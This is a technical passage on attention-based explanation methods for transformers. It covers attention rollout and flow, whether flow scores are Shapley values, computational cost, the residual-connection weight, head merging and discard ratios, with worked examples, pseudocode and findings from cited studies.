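*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) used flow to compare language models with people's eye movements during reading. Flow through BERT matched the time readers spent on each word far better than BERT's last-layer attention, which showed little or no correlation. The results changed little whether the flow started from an early, middle or late layer. Abnar and Zuidema's correlations also stopped rising after layer 3. One would expect both results if cuts near the input determined most of the scores.

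A match with gaze is evidence that scores are plausible, but Brandl and colleagues also tested whether the scores identified the words the model needed. They gave a fine-tuned BERT the words of a sentence one by one, in the order of their scores, and tracked the probability of the true label. Orders based on flow through BERT's own attention did worse than orders based on relevance propagation through two much smaller networks trained separately on the same tasks. Brandl and colleagues link this to how evenly the scores are spread. On the sentiment task, the entropy of the flow scores was about 3.6 bits, against 4.09 for a uniform map and 2.9 or less for the two small networks. Evenness can't be the whole explanation, because readers' gaze was nearly as spread out, at 3.4 bits, and ordered the words better than flow on the other task, relation extraction.

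### Are flow scores Shapley values?

Flow gained some of its reputation from a theoretical claim. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where a group of players earns a payoff together and has to divide it fairly. The payoff function v gives the amount v(S) that any subset S of the players would earn alone. To find a player's Shapley value, let the n players join one at a time, record how much the payoff rises when player i joins, and average over all possible orders:

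$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{players before } i \text{, and } i) - v(\text{players before } i)\big].$$

Shapley values sum to the payoff of the whole group. A player who never adds anything gets zero, and two players who always add the same amount get the same value. When two games are combined, each player's value is the sum of their values in the separate games. No other division has all these properties, which makes Shapley values attractive as explanations. They usually take a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each added player.

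Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that attention flow provides Shapley values with little computation. Their players are tokens in the same layer, and the payoff of a subset is the flow that passes through its members. They compute the maximum flow once, for the whole graph. They reason that blocking one token removes only that token's flow, because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them. A token therefore adds the same amount to any subset it joins, and that amount is its Shapley value.

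Metzger and colleagues objected that tokens can compete for capacity further along the network even if no edge connects them. In their counterexample, one token attends to two others with a weight of 0.5 each, but the edge leading onward from it has a capacity of only 0.5. Either of the two can fill that edge alone, so how much flow one adds depends on whether the other is already included.

The three-token example has the same structure. If the payoff is the joint maximum flow, it is 0.6 for a alone, 0.6 for b alone, and 0.8 for the two together. The first patch to be added contributes 0.6 and the second contributes 0.2, so each patch's Shapley value, its average over the two orders, is 0.4. The flow scores of 0.6 can't be the Shapley values of this game, because they sum to 1.2 and Shapley values must sum to the joint payoff of 0.8.

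Using one fixed flow, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky do, gives scores with the correct sum, but the way that sum is divided is arbitrary. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht pointed out that a network can have many maximum flows, all with the same total. In the example, 0.4 passes through position a, and any split of it between the two patches is allowed. Depending on the solver, patch a may get anything from 0.2 to 0.6, and patch b gets the rest of the 0.8. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built each graph in two equivalent ways, one with all edges reversed, and got different scores for every sentence they tried. The separate maximum that Abnar and Zuidema use for each token doesn't have this ambiguity, because its value is unique.

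Both groups of critics proposed a fix. Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. The flows are then Shapley values, but only trivially, as they acknowledge, because defining payoffs this way turns any list of scores into Shapley values. That includes the rollout scores of 0.36 and 0.28, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's paper states that rollout scores can't be Shapley values of any game.

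Azarkhalili and Libbrecht instead add a barrier term to the optimization, which penalizes edges that are nearly empty or nearly full and so selects a single flow. This removes the ambiguity, but their proof again computes one flow for the whole graph and adds up its parts, so it doesn't account for competition either. The example gives a different answer under each definition:

| Definition | Patch a | Patch b | Sum |
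|---|---|---|---|
| Separate maximum flow for each patch | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| One joint maximum flow, any solver | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.8 |
| One joint flow chosen by a weak barrier | about 0.43 | about 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Shapley values of the joint-flow game | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Even the last row depends on which inputs count as players. If the CLS token's own input is one of them, it gets 0.4 and each patch gets 0.3.

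Even if the proof were correct, it would reveal little about the model, because the payoff in all these games is an amount of flow through the attention graph, not a prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that this payoff doesn't measure correctness but say that it reflects the model's confidence. It is hard to see how, since the calculation never uses the classifier's output. The guarantee that an irrelevant player gets zero also never applies in practice. Softmax weights are always positive, so every token in an encoder has some flow, including tokens the prediction doesn't depend on.

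### Cost, and why flow is rare for images

Abnar and Zuidema give the running time of attention flow as order d²n⁴ for d layers and n tokens. The network has on the order of dn nodes and dn² edges. Good general algorithms solve a flow problem in time proportional to nodes times edges, or d²n³, and a map requires solving one problem for each of the n tokens. For ViT-Base, the total is about 2 × 10¹¹ steps, more than 2,500 times as many as the full rollout product takes. Halving the patch width quadruples the number of tokens and multiplies the bound by 256.

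These are worst-case figures, but flow was also much slower than rollout in measured tests. On a ten-word sentence, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht needed 2.3 seconds for flow and 0.15 seconds for rollout. On paragraphs of up to about 300 tokens, Jin and colleagues needed about 73 seconds per paragraph for flow and 0.1 milliseconds for rollout. Rollout also uses matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do especially well, whereas flow algorithms usually run step by step on an ordinary processor.

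Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments on ViT and BERT because of the computation it requires, and *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a perturbation method for large models, left it out for the same reason. As a result, there is little evidence about how flow performs on image classifiers. The comparisons with rollout described above all use text.

To shorten the computation, Metzger and colleagues suggest skipping layers, averaging neighbouring ones, or grouping tokens into a single node. Before solving, *FlowPrune* uses the relation between flows and cuts to remove edges and layers that barely affect the result. In its experiments on the language model LLaMA and the image-and-text model LLaVA, the resulting scores agreed closely with the original flow scores, which shows that the shortcut is accurate but not that the scores are faithful. In theory, recent algorithms solve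 one flow problem in time nearly proportional to the number of edges, which would reduce the time for a whole map to roughly dn³. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht list these algorithms but implemented an older, slower one.

Measuring each token's effect directly may be faster than estimating it with flow. In Jin and colleagues' timings, replacing every token in turn and rerunning the model took 4.4 seconds per paragraph for one model and 11.4 for the other, on a graphics processor without batching. Flow took much longer to estimate the same effects, and its estimates were poor in these decoders. For a ViT-Base image, removing each patch once takes 196 runs of the model, which a graphics processor can process in a few batches.

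## Choosing the weight of the residual connection

Rollout and the usual form of flow mix every attention matrix with the identity matrix in equal parts, 0.5A + 0.5I. Abnar and Zuidema derived this proportion from a simplified picture of a layer and did not measure it in a trained model. In later measurements, attention's share was mostly well below one half. Rollout applies the same proportion in every layer, so any error in it compounds.

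### Where one half comes from

Rollout reduces the attention part of a ViT layer to V + AV, where the rows of V are the token vectors and A is the average of the heads' attention matrices. It drops the normalization, so that the heads average the same vectors that the residual connection carries. It also replaces each head's product of value and output projections with the identity matrix divided by the number of heads, so that the sum over heads becomes AV.

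The value and output projections can't really act as the identity. In ViT-Base, each head reduces 768-dimensional vectors to 64 dimensions, so the product of its two projection matrices is never close to the identity. The sum of these products over all 12 heads could be, but that would help only if the heads attended to the same tokens.

Halving I + A also assumes that the two branches have equal size. Suppose a token's own vector has length 10 and the attention output has length 2. Both have a coefficient of 1 in the sum, but the result is mostly the token's own vector. Even if the projections were the identity, attention would tend to contribute less than half, because averaging equally long vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector.

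Adding a second identity matrix to each layer for the MLP's residual connection would not change the mixing. The MLP works on one position at a time, as *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) also notes, so the mixing matrices for the MLP and its residual path are both the identity, and 0.5I + 0.5I = I.

But the MLP can change the proportions within a vector. If a token's vector contains content from patches a and b, the MLP may amplify what came from a and cancel what came from b. Rollout assumes that the MLP leaves these proportions unchanged.

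### How the weight changes the paths

Replacing one half with a general attention share α gives

$$M_l = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha A_l,$$

where 1 − α is the residual weight. Rola uses this form to cover both standard rollout (α = 0.5) and the product of raw attention matrices (α = 1). Expanding the product over L layers sorts the paths by how many attention steps they take:

$$R = (1-\alpha)^L I + \alpha(1-\alpha)^{L-1}\sum_l A_l + \alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{L-2}\sum_{l>m} A_lA_m + \cdots + \alpha^L A_L\cdots A_1.$$

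At each layer, a path either follows the residual connection or takes an attention step, which makes 4,096 combinations for 12 layers. Every product of attention matrices is row-stochastic, so the coefficients alone determine how much weight each combination gets. The total weight of paths with k attention steps is binomial:

$$P(k) = \binom{L}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{L-k}, \qquad \text{with mean } \alpha L.$$

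For a 12-layer model, the difference between α = 0.5 and α = 0.2 is large:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of attention steps | 6 | 2.4 |
| Weight with no attention step | 0.02% | 6.9% |
| Weight with one step | 0.3% | 20.6% |
| Weight with two steps | 1.6% | 28.3% |
| Weight with three or more steps | 98.1% | 44.2% |

With α = 0.2, about 7% of the weight stays at its original position through every layer. In the CLS row, this weight falls on the CLS token, so it is left out of the map.

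The one-step term is the sum of the raw attention matrices. As α approaches 0, the ranking of the patches therefore approaches their ranking by the CLS token's raw attention averaged over all layers, with no indirect paths. At α = 1, every path takes an attention step in each of the 12 layers. The residual weight thus determines how much the map reflects direct attention from the CLS token to the patches rather than long indirect routes.

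In the three-token example, the raw attention rows in layer 1 are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) for C, (0, 0.2, 0.8) for a and (0, 0, 1) for b, and the row of C in layer 2 is (0.2, 0.8, 0). With α = 0.2, the layer 1 rows become (0.84, 0.08, 0.08), (0, 0.84, 0.16) and (0, 0, 1), and the layer 2 row of C becomes (0.84, 0.16, 0). The scores are then

- a: 0.84 × 0.08 + 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.202
- b: 0.84 × 0.08 + 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.093

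Other values of α give these results:

| α | C | Patch a | Patch b | Ratio of a to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.043 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.706 | 0.202 | 0.093 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.280 | 1.3 |
| 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.720 | 0.3 |

Patch b depends more on the route through a, which takes two attention steps, so its score shrinks faster as α falls. When α is above 0.625, the ranking reverses. The attention matrices are the same in every row of the table, so only α changes which patch appears more important.

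### Measuring the real balance

The most detailed measurements come from language encoders. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the output of each attention block into a sum of vectors, one for each input token, without any approximation. The split covers attention, the residual connection and the normalization that follows, but not the MLP. They then compared the length of everything that came from other tokens with the length of what came from the token itself. If c is the first length and s the second, their mixing ratio is c/(c + s). These are the averages over 992 Wikipedia passages:

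| What the calculation uses | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights, mixed equally with the identity | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, with residual connection and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The one-half rule gives a ratio slightly below 50% because a token's attention to itself counts as its own content. The measured ratios are less than half as large and correspond to an α of roughly 0.2.

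Kobayashi and colleagues traced the low ratios to several causes. They estimated that the value and output projections in BERT-base shrink a typical vector to 0.88 of its length. Heads also tend to give large weights to tokens whose projected vectors are short, which means much of the attention adds little. The learned scaling in the normalization step reduces attention's share further.

No single α fits even one model. In BERT-base, the ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across individual tokens and layers. It was generally higher in early layers, and in the middle and late layers it was higher for masked words, which the model has to predict from context, than for other words. The ratio also varied with model size, averaging 37% in the very small BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large.

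These figures may not apply to vision transformers, because BERT normalizes after adding the residual connection and a ViT normalizes before attention. In a ViT, each layer adds its output to a running sum that is not rescaled until after the last layer, so a block's share depends on how large the sum already is.

*Going deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) provides one measurement for images. The paper introduced LayerScale to make deep ViTs easier to train. LayerScale multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learned factor before adding it to the residual connection. The factors start at 0.1 for models of up to 18 layers and at one in a million for those deeper than 24. In a trained 36-layer model, a block's output was on average 20% as long as the vector it was added to. If the weights are proportional to these lengths, α is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17.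 Over 36 layers, a path then takes 6 attention steps on average, compared with 18 under the one-half rule.

The learned scaling factors in DINOv2 are LayerScale factors too, but α can't be read directly from them. As Touvron and colleagues point out, software can merge the factors into the preceding weight matrix without changing what the network computes. A small factor may therefore follow a matrix with large entries, so the balance can be judged only from the length of the final output.

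The CLS token and the patches also change at different depths. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared the lengths of the two branches in a ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches. The CLS vector hardly changed in the first few layers and changed quickly in the later ones, mostly through the MLP. Patch vectors changed mostly in the early layers. A constant α would therefore weight attention too heavily for the CLS token in early layers, relative to later ones, and too lightly for the patches.

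*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) recomputed the CLS output of DINOv2 ViTs from either the patch features or the residual connection alone, and compared each version with the normal output. In the larger models, the residual connection accounted for most of the output. The paper concludes that this connection disconnects the CLS output from the patch tokens. That is true of the patch vectors in the layer studied, but the CLS output is still connected to the image. The CLS token starts as the same learned constant for every image, so any image-specific information in the residual connection must have arrived through attention in earlier layers. In rollout, α = 0.5 therefore gives too much weight to what the CLS token attends to in the late layers of the larger models.

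*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, a large decoder language model. The layers' contributions drop sharply relative to the residual vector near the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers.

All these measurements use vector length or overall similarity as a stand-in for importance. But a short vector can still determine the prediction if it points in a direction the classifier is sensitive to. The measurements are good evidence that a weight of one half doesn't describe the layers accurately, but they don't prove that a map with a measured α is more faithful.

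### Corrections based on vector norms

Several methods compute the mixture for each token instead of fixing it, but still multiply matrices across layers as rollout does. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends Kobayashi and colleagues' split to the layer's second normalization and uses the lengths of the resulting vectors as matrix entries. ALTI, introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022), instead scores each vector by how close it lies to the block's output, which takes direction into account. On sentiment classification with BERT, removing the top-ranked words lowered the predicted class's probability by an average of 0.074 for rollout, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.317 for ALTI. TokenTM, a method for ViTs introduced in *Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024), multiplies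 attention by the ratio of each token vector's length after the projections to its length before them, and by a factor for the change in direction. It also weights attention by class gradients. Its maps overlapped with outlines of the objects by 64.2%, against 39.4% for rollout.

These totals combine several changes, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from a better residual weight. Modarressi and colleagues tested that separately. They fine-tuned BERT on three text datasets and computed the rank correlation between each version of rollout and a gradient-based importance score:

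| Matrices multiplied across layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, no identity | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, equal mixture | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured balance | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, equal mixture | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured balance | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

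With plain attention weights, the equal mixture did no better overall than leaving out the identity matrix. Measuring the balance for each token raised the correlation with a gradient score by 0.3 to 0.4. Replacing attention weights with vector lengths helped even more on two of the datasets, so a better α fixes only part of the problem. Gradient scores have the weaknesses described earlier, but Ferrando and colleagues' word-removal results suggest the same conclusion.

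The results of these corrections depend on how much of each layer the calculation includes. When Modarressi and colleagues included the first normalization in each layer but not the second, the correlation on SST-2 fell from 0.73 to −0.21. They found that a few channels have extreme scaling factors in both normalizations, in opposite directions, and suspect that the effects partly cancel when the analysis includes both. Adding the second normalization made almost no difference to ALTI when Ferrando and colleagues tested it, possibly because ALTI's distance measure gives extreme channels less influence.

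For images, the evidence is weaker. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, an existing method that weights attention by gradients but leaves the identity matrix unchanged reached an overlap of 61.6%, so most of TokenTM's advantage over rollout doesn't come from vector lengths. In their breakdown of TokenTM's components, adding the length and direction factors raised the overlap from 58.3% to 60.3% and changed the perturbation scores by less than one point. The direction factors in the published formula sum to 1 over all tokens, so for ViT-Base they average 1/197. Unless the length ratios are very large, the attention term is therefore tiny next to the identity matrix, and TokenTM comes close to adding up the layers separately, as rollout does when α approaches 0.

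*SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) applied the text methods directly to vision transformers, where they were not competitive with the best methods designed for images. On a ViT-Base with 8-pixel patches, ALTI produced maps that were almost entirely zero and did worse than a random ranking. On a larger model, EVA Large, ALTI was competitive, but GlobEnc's scores nearly vanished. Mehri and colleagues attribute these failures to the multiplication of small numbers across layers, together with a step in ALTI that sets weak contributions to exactly zero. Small scores alone would not be a problem because they can be rescaled, but patches that score exactly zero can't be ranked against each other.

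Relevance propagation needs no preset α, because it divides relevance between the two branches according to the values in each.

### Reporting and testing the choice

Anyone who publishes a rollout map should state the residual weight, even if it is the default of one half. Some code changes the weight in ways that are easy to miss. If a program discards low attention weights, adds the identity matrix and then normalizes the rows, a row that kept 60% of its attention ends up with an α of 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. Comparisons between models also require care, because the mean number of attention steps in a path is αL. With the same α, paths in a 24-layer model have on average twice as many attention steps as paths in a 12-layer model.

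Varying α costs almost nothing once the attention matrices are in memory:

```
for alpha in [0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5]:
    r = zeros(n);  r[CLS] = 1
    for A in reversed(mean_attention):     # last layer to first
        r = (1 - alpha) * r + alpha * (r @ A)
    maps[alpha] = r[num_special:]          # scores of the patches
```

The rank correlation between maps computed with different values of α shows whether the overall ranking of patches stays the same, and the overlap between their top 10% of patches shows whether the highlighted region stays the same. Both are better checks than comparing heatmaps by eye. If the top patches change between α = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the map alone can't support a claim about which region mattered most.

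In addition to the sweep, it is useful to measure the balance in the model. During the forward pass, the user can record the length of each token's vector as it enters the attention part of a layer, and the length of the attention output that the layer adds to it, after any LayerScale factor. Dividing the second length by the sum of the two gives the attention share for that token in that layer. The update then becomes `r = (1 - s) * r + (r * s) @ A`, where s contains the layer's shares. This is cruder than GlobEnc or ALTI because it still assumes that every attended token contributes in proportion to its weight, but it replaces the arbitrary one half with a value measured from the model.

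A ranking that stays the same for every α may still be unfaithful, since all the versions share rollout's other assumptions. If the rankings differ, choosing the α that produces the most convincing picture favors plausibility over faithfulness. A better method is to choose α with a perturbation test on one set of images and report results on another.

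## Combining the heads and selecting the layers

Rollout and flow both begin by averaging the heads of each layer, which reduces the 12 attention matrices in each ViT-Base layer to one. Some programs merge the heads differently or leave out layers. These choices can change a map as much as the residual weight does, and several of them also change the residual weight.

### Why a head does not continue into the next layer

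A layer projects the outputs of its heads and adds them up, leaving one vector per token. Every head in the next layer computes its queries, keys and values from these vectors. Head 3 in layer 2 therefore works on the combined output of all the heads in layer 1 and has no special link to head 3 in layer 1.

The numbering of heads is arbitrary. Swapping heads 1 and 3 in one layer, along with their projection matrices, doesn't change the sum or the function the network computes. But it does change the product of head 3's attention matrices over all the layers, so that product can't describe anything about the network itself.

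Abnar and Zuidema attribute the mixing of heads to the MLP, while Metzger and colleagues attribute it to the output projection. The projection is the better explanation, because the layer adds up the heads before the MLP runs and would do so even in a transformer without MLPs.

### Averaging heads means averaging over head sequences

Mixing the averaged matrix with the identity gives the same result as mixing each head with the identity and then averaging. If M_l^(h) = 0.5A_l^(h) + 0.5I is the mixed matrix of head h in layer l, then multiplying out the averages gives

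$$R = \prod_{l=L}^{1}\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} M_l^{(h)}\Big) = \frac{1}{H^L}\sum_{h_1,\ldots,h_L} M_L^{(h_L)}\cdots M_1^{(h_1)}.$$

Each term in the sum picks one head from every layer, and all H^L possible sequences of heads have equal weight. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 12^12 sequences, or about 8.9 trillion. Only 12 of them use the same head number in every layer.

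The three-token example shows this with two heads per layer. These raw attention rows average to the ones used before:

| Row | Head 1 | Head 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, C | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) |
| Layer 1, a | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.2, 0.8) |
| Layer 1, b | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Layer 2, C | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8, 0) |

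After mixing each head equally with the identity, the four sequences give C these scores:

| Head in layer 1 | Head in layer 2 | C | Patch a | Patch b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| **Mean** | | **0.36** | **0.36** | **0.28** |

The mean equals the earlier rollout row, but it doesn't show that the higher-scoring patch depends on which head the sequence uses in layer 1. Patch a scores higher whenever the sequence uses head 1 there, and patch b scores higher whenever it uses head 2.

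The table also shows that a map that follows one head number through the layers depends on the arbitrary order of the heads. For head 1, patch a gets 0.42 and patch b gets 0.09. Swapping the two heads in layer 1 doesn't change the network, but the same procedure then gives patch a 0.22 and patch b 0.43, which reverses their ranking.

### What equal weights miss

In a real network, the head sequences don't carry equal amounts of information. Leaving out normalization, the MLPs and the residual connection, the sequence h_1, h_2 contributes

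$$A_2^{(h_2)}A_1^{(h_1)}\,Z\,W_1^{(h_1)}W_2^{(h_2)},$$

where the rows of Z are the input vectors and each W is a head's value matrix times its part of the output projection. If the second W maps the vectors produced by the first nearly to zero, almost nothing passes through that sequence, however large its attention weights are. Rollout still gives it a weight of 1/H^L.

The same problem arises for individual tokens. Suppose a head gives token p a weight of 0.9 and token q a weight of 0.1. After the projections, p's vector has length 0.1 and q's has length 5. The head then adds a vector of length 0.09 from p and one of length 0.5 from q, so p has 90% of the attention weight but only about 15% of the total length. Kobayashi and colleagues found that heads in BERT tend to give large weights to tokens with short projected vectors, which suggests that such cases are common, at least in text.

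Heads can also cancel each other out. If two heads each give token p a weight of 0.8, and their projections turn p into the vectors v and −v, their contributions sum to 0.8v − 0.8v = 0. The average attention to p is 0.8, yet p contributes nothing through these heads. Methods that merge only the attention matrices cannot avoid this error, but methods such as GlobEnc avoid it within a layer because they add up the heads' vectors for each token before measuring the length of the sum.

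### Maximum and minimum

Taking the mean weights all heads equally and keeps every row's sum at 1, but it dilutes a high weight that only one head assigns. If one of 12 heads gives a patch a weight of 0.6 and the others give it almost none, the mean is about 0.05.

*Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, a widely copied code repository that Jacob Gildenblat published in 2020, offers two alternatives to the mean. The maximum takes the largest weight that any head gives to each pair of tokens, so one strongly focused head is enough to create a strong edge. The minimum takes the smallest, so an edge is strong only if every head gives the pair a large weight. According to the repository's description, the minimum appears to work better than the mean, and so does the maximum if the program also discards low weights. The repository supports this with example pictures but no measurements.

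The earlier arithmetic gives some reason to prefer the minimum to the maximum. When one head gives most of its weight to a token with a very short value vector, the maximum keeps that misleading weight in full, the mean divides it by the number of heads, and the minimum usually removes it. But the minimum also removes large weights that only a specialized head assigns, and with 12 or 16 heads there may be few edges to which every head gives a large weight.

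Neither option preserves the row sums. A row of maxima sums to between 1 and H, and a row of minima sums to at most 1. Most code adds the identity matrix before it normalizes the rows. As with discarded weights, this changes the attention share, which becomes s/(1 + s) for a row with sum s. In the example, this happens to the row of C in layer 1, and the last column shows the final map:

| Merging | Row of C in layer 1 | Sum | Attention share | Scores of C, a, b |
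|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.28 |
| Maximum | (0.4, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.29, 0.37, 0.34 |
| Minimum | (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.52, 0.34, 0.14 |

Taking the maximum across heads gives attention more weight where the heads disagree, and taking the minimum gives it less. With 12 heads that attend to entirely different tokens, the maximum would raise the attention share to 0.92, but measurements of trained models mostly put that share well below one half.

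Normalizing before adding the identity keeps the share at its chosen value:

```
A = merge(heads)                         # mean, maximum or minimum
s = A.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)
A = where(s > 0, A / s, identity(n))     # every row sums to 1 again
M = (1 - alpha) * identity(n) + alpha * A
```

With α = 0.5, taking the maximum across heads gives scores of 0.39, 0.34 and 0.27, much closer to the mean's scores. In this example, most of the difference between the maximum and the mean came from the changed residual weight. The minimum still differs, with scores of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

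### The discard ratio

Gildenblat's code also has a discard ratio, the share of attention weights that it sets to zero in each layer after merging the heads. Copies of the code often use 0.9. This is the default in both the *vit_explainability* module of the vision library Quadra, which merges by the mean, and PnPXAI's *AttentionRollout*, which merges by the minimum. Two programs offering "attention rollout" can therefore produce different maps of the same image, and neither of these two uses Abnar and Zuidema's method by default.

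The argument for discarding small weights is that softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so each row has many small weights that may be noise. Together, though, these weights can make up much of the row's total. If 177 of 197 tokens each get a weight of 0.003, they account for 53% of it.

Discarding low weights can make a diffuse map look sharp. Suppose the CLS token's weights on the 196 patches all lie between 0.0050 and 0.0052, and only the 20 highest are kept. The other 176 patches get no direct attention from the CLS token in that layer, although their weights were at most 4% lower. If the same happens in other layers, the heatmap shows a few bright patches on a dark background, and a reader would conclude that the model focused on them.

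The cut applies to the whole matrix, not to each row. In ViT-Base, a ratio of 0.9 keeps about 3,900 of 38,809 weights, or 20 per row on average, but a row of nearly equal weights may keep none. If this happens to the CLS token's row, the token draws only on itself in that layer after the program adds the identity and normalizes. The discard ratio can therefore remove the layers in which the CLS token attends broadly.

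According to comments in Quadra's code, the class token is exempt from discarding, but the code doesn't exempt it. PnPXAI exempts at most one weight, the class token's attention to itself, which isn't part of the map. PnPXAI then normalizes the rows correctly, while Quadra normalizes the wrong dimension, the error described earlier. But PnPXAI multiplies each new matrix on the right, which is correct only if the list of matrices starts with the last layer.

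Unlike scaling a finished map, discarding can change the order of the scores and create ties at zero, but people usually choose the ratio for its effect on the picture. Khodorivsko and Spigler (2024), in *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images*, applied Gildenblat's code to a transformer that sorted street photographs into four risk levels. They set the ratio to 0.8 to make the visualizations clearer, but still found no clear insight in the attention maps. That conclusion was reasonable for a model with 43% accuracy, however clear the maps were.

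A publication that uses a discard ratio should state it and also show the map at a ratio of 0. If the highlighted region appears only at high ratios, the threshold produced it. Automatic tuning needs similar care. PnPXAI lets an optimizer choose among 60 combinations of three ways of merging heads and 20 discard ratios, and the combination that performs best on one set of images will tend to do worse on new ones.

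### Following a single head

An appendix to Abnar and Zuidema's paper describes how to examine one head without ignoring the mixing. For head k in layer i, they use that head's matrix in layer i only, and merge all the heads in the layers below:

$$R^{(i,k)} = A_i^{(k)}\,M_{i-1}\cdots M_1.$$

Row j of the result estimates which input tokens head k draws on when it updates position j. All the factors are row-stochastic, so the rows still sum to 1. The appendix describes summing the heads in the lower layers, but an implementation should average them, because summing H heads would make the attention part H times as large as the residual part.

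Because this calculation leaves out everything above layer i, it explains a head but not a prediction. To see how a head in layer i affects the rollout map, one can use the head's mixed matrix in that layer and the averaged matrices in all the others. This gives one map per head, and the mean of these maps over the heads of layer i equals the ordinary rollout map. In the example, head 1 in layer 2 gives patches a and b scores of 0.32 and 0.26, and head 2 gives them 0.40 and 0.30. The mean scores are 0.36 for a and 0.28 for b.

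Metzger and colleagues build a flow network from the same head number in every layer. They warn that a head's task can be independent of the tasks in earlier layers, but say that in practice heads with the same number tend to keep the same task across layers. They support this with a handful of examples. In one, a model translates "The pilot lost her suitcase" into German and makes the pilot male. One head's flow concentrates on "pilot lost her" and another's on "pilot" and "suitcase". The researchers infer that the second head has little to do with the biased translation, but they don't test this by disabling either head. Nothing in the architecture ties together heads with the same number, so showing that they tend to share a task would require measurements over many inputs.

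Another example from Metzger and colleagues does show how much averaging can hide. A sentiment model rated "John is a good killer." as negative with a probability of 0.89, but as positive with a probability of 0.59 after they added a smiling emoji. The emoji clearly changed the answer, yet it scored low in the flow map with averaged heads, where "killer" scored highest among the ordinary words. The averaged map therefore missed the decisive token. When they computed the flow for each head separately, some heads had a flow of 1.0 to the emoji, the maximum. This is only one sentence, however, and the separate flows again link heads with the same number across layers.

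### Weighting heads by importance

A weighted average of the heads is a compromise between treating them all equally and selecting one. If the weights in each layer are non-negative and sum to 1, the rows of the merged matrix also sum to 1 and need no renormalization. Good weights are hard to find, but relevance propagation can supply them. In *Generic Attention Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi Modal and Encoder Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) note that Voita and colleagues used relevance propagation to rank heads, but not to produce a heatmap.

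*GMAR* derives each head's weight from gradients. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the attention weights, then reduces each head's gradients to one number, either the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) or the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). It divides each head's number by the total over all heads, so that the head weights sum to 1.

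These weights address only some of the problems above. If all of a head's projected vectors are very short, its gradients are small and so is its weight. But a head that is useful overall keeps a large weight even if it attends mostly to one token with a short vector. Two heads that cancel have gradients of equal size and opposite sign, so they get equal weights, and a head that lowers the class score can count as much as one that raises it. A separate method, which weights each entry of the matrix by its own gradient, keeps more of this information.

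The published algorithm has two further problems if one reads it literally. It computes one weight per head number and uses it in every layer, which assumes that heads with the same number belong together. It also adds the identity matrix after each multiplication and not to the attention matrix before it:

$$R \leftarrow R\,A_l + \alpha I.$$

Each layer then adds α to the row sums, so they reach 1 + αL. The update also excludes paths that take an attention step, follow the residual connection past a layer, and then take another attention step, although such paths make up most of ordinary rollout. (Here α is a coefficient on the identity matrix and not the attention share.)

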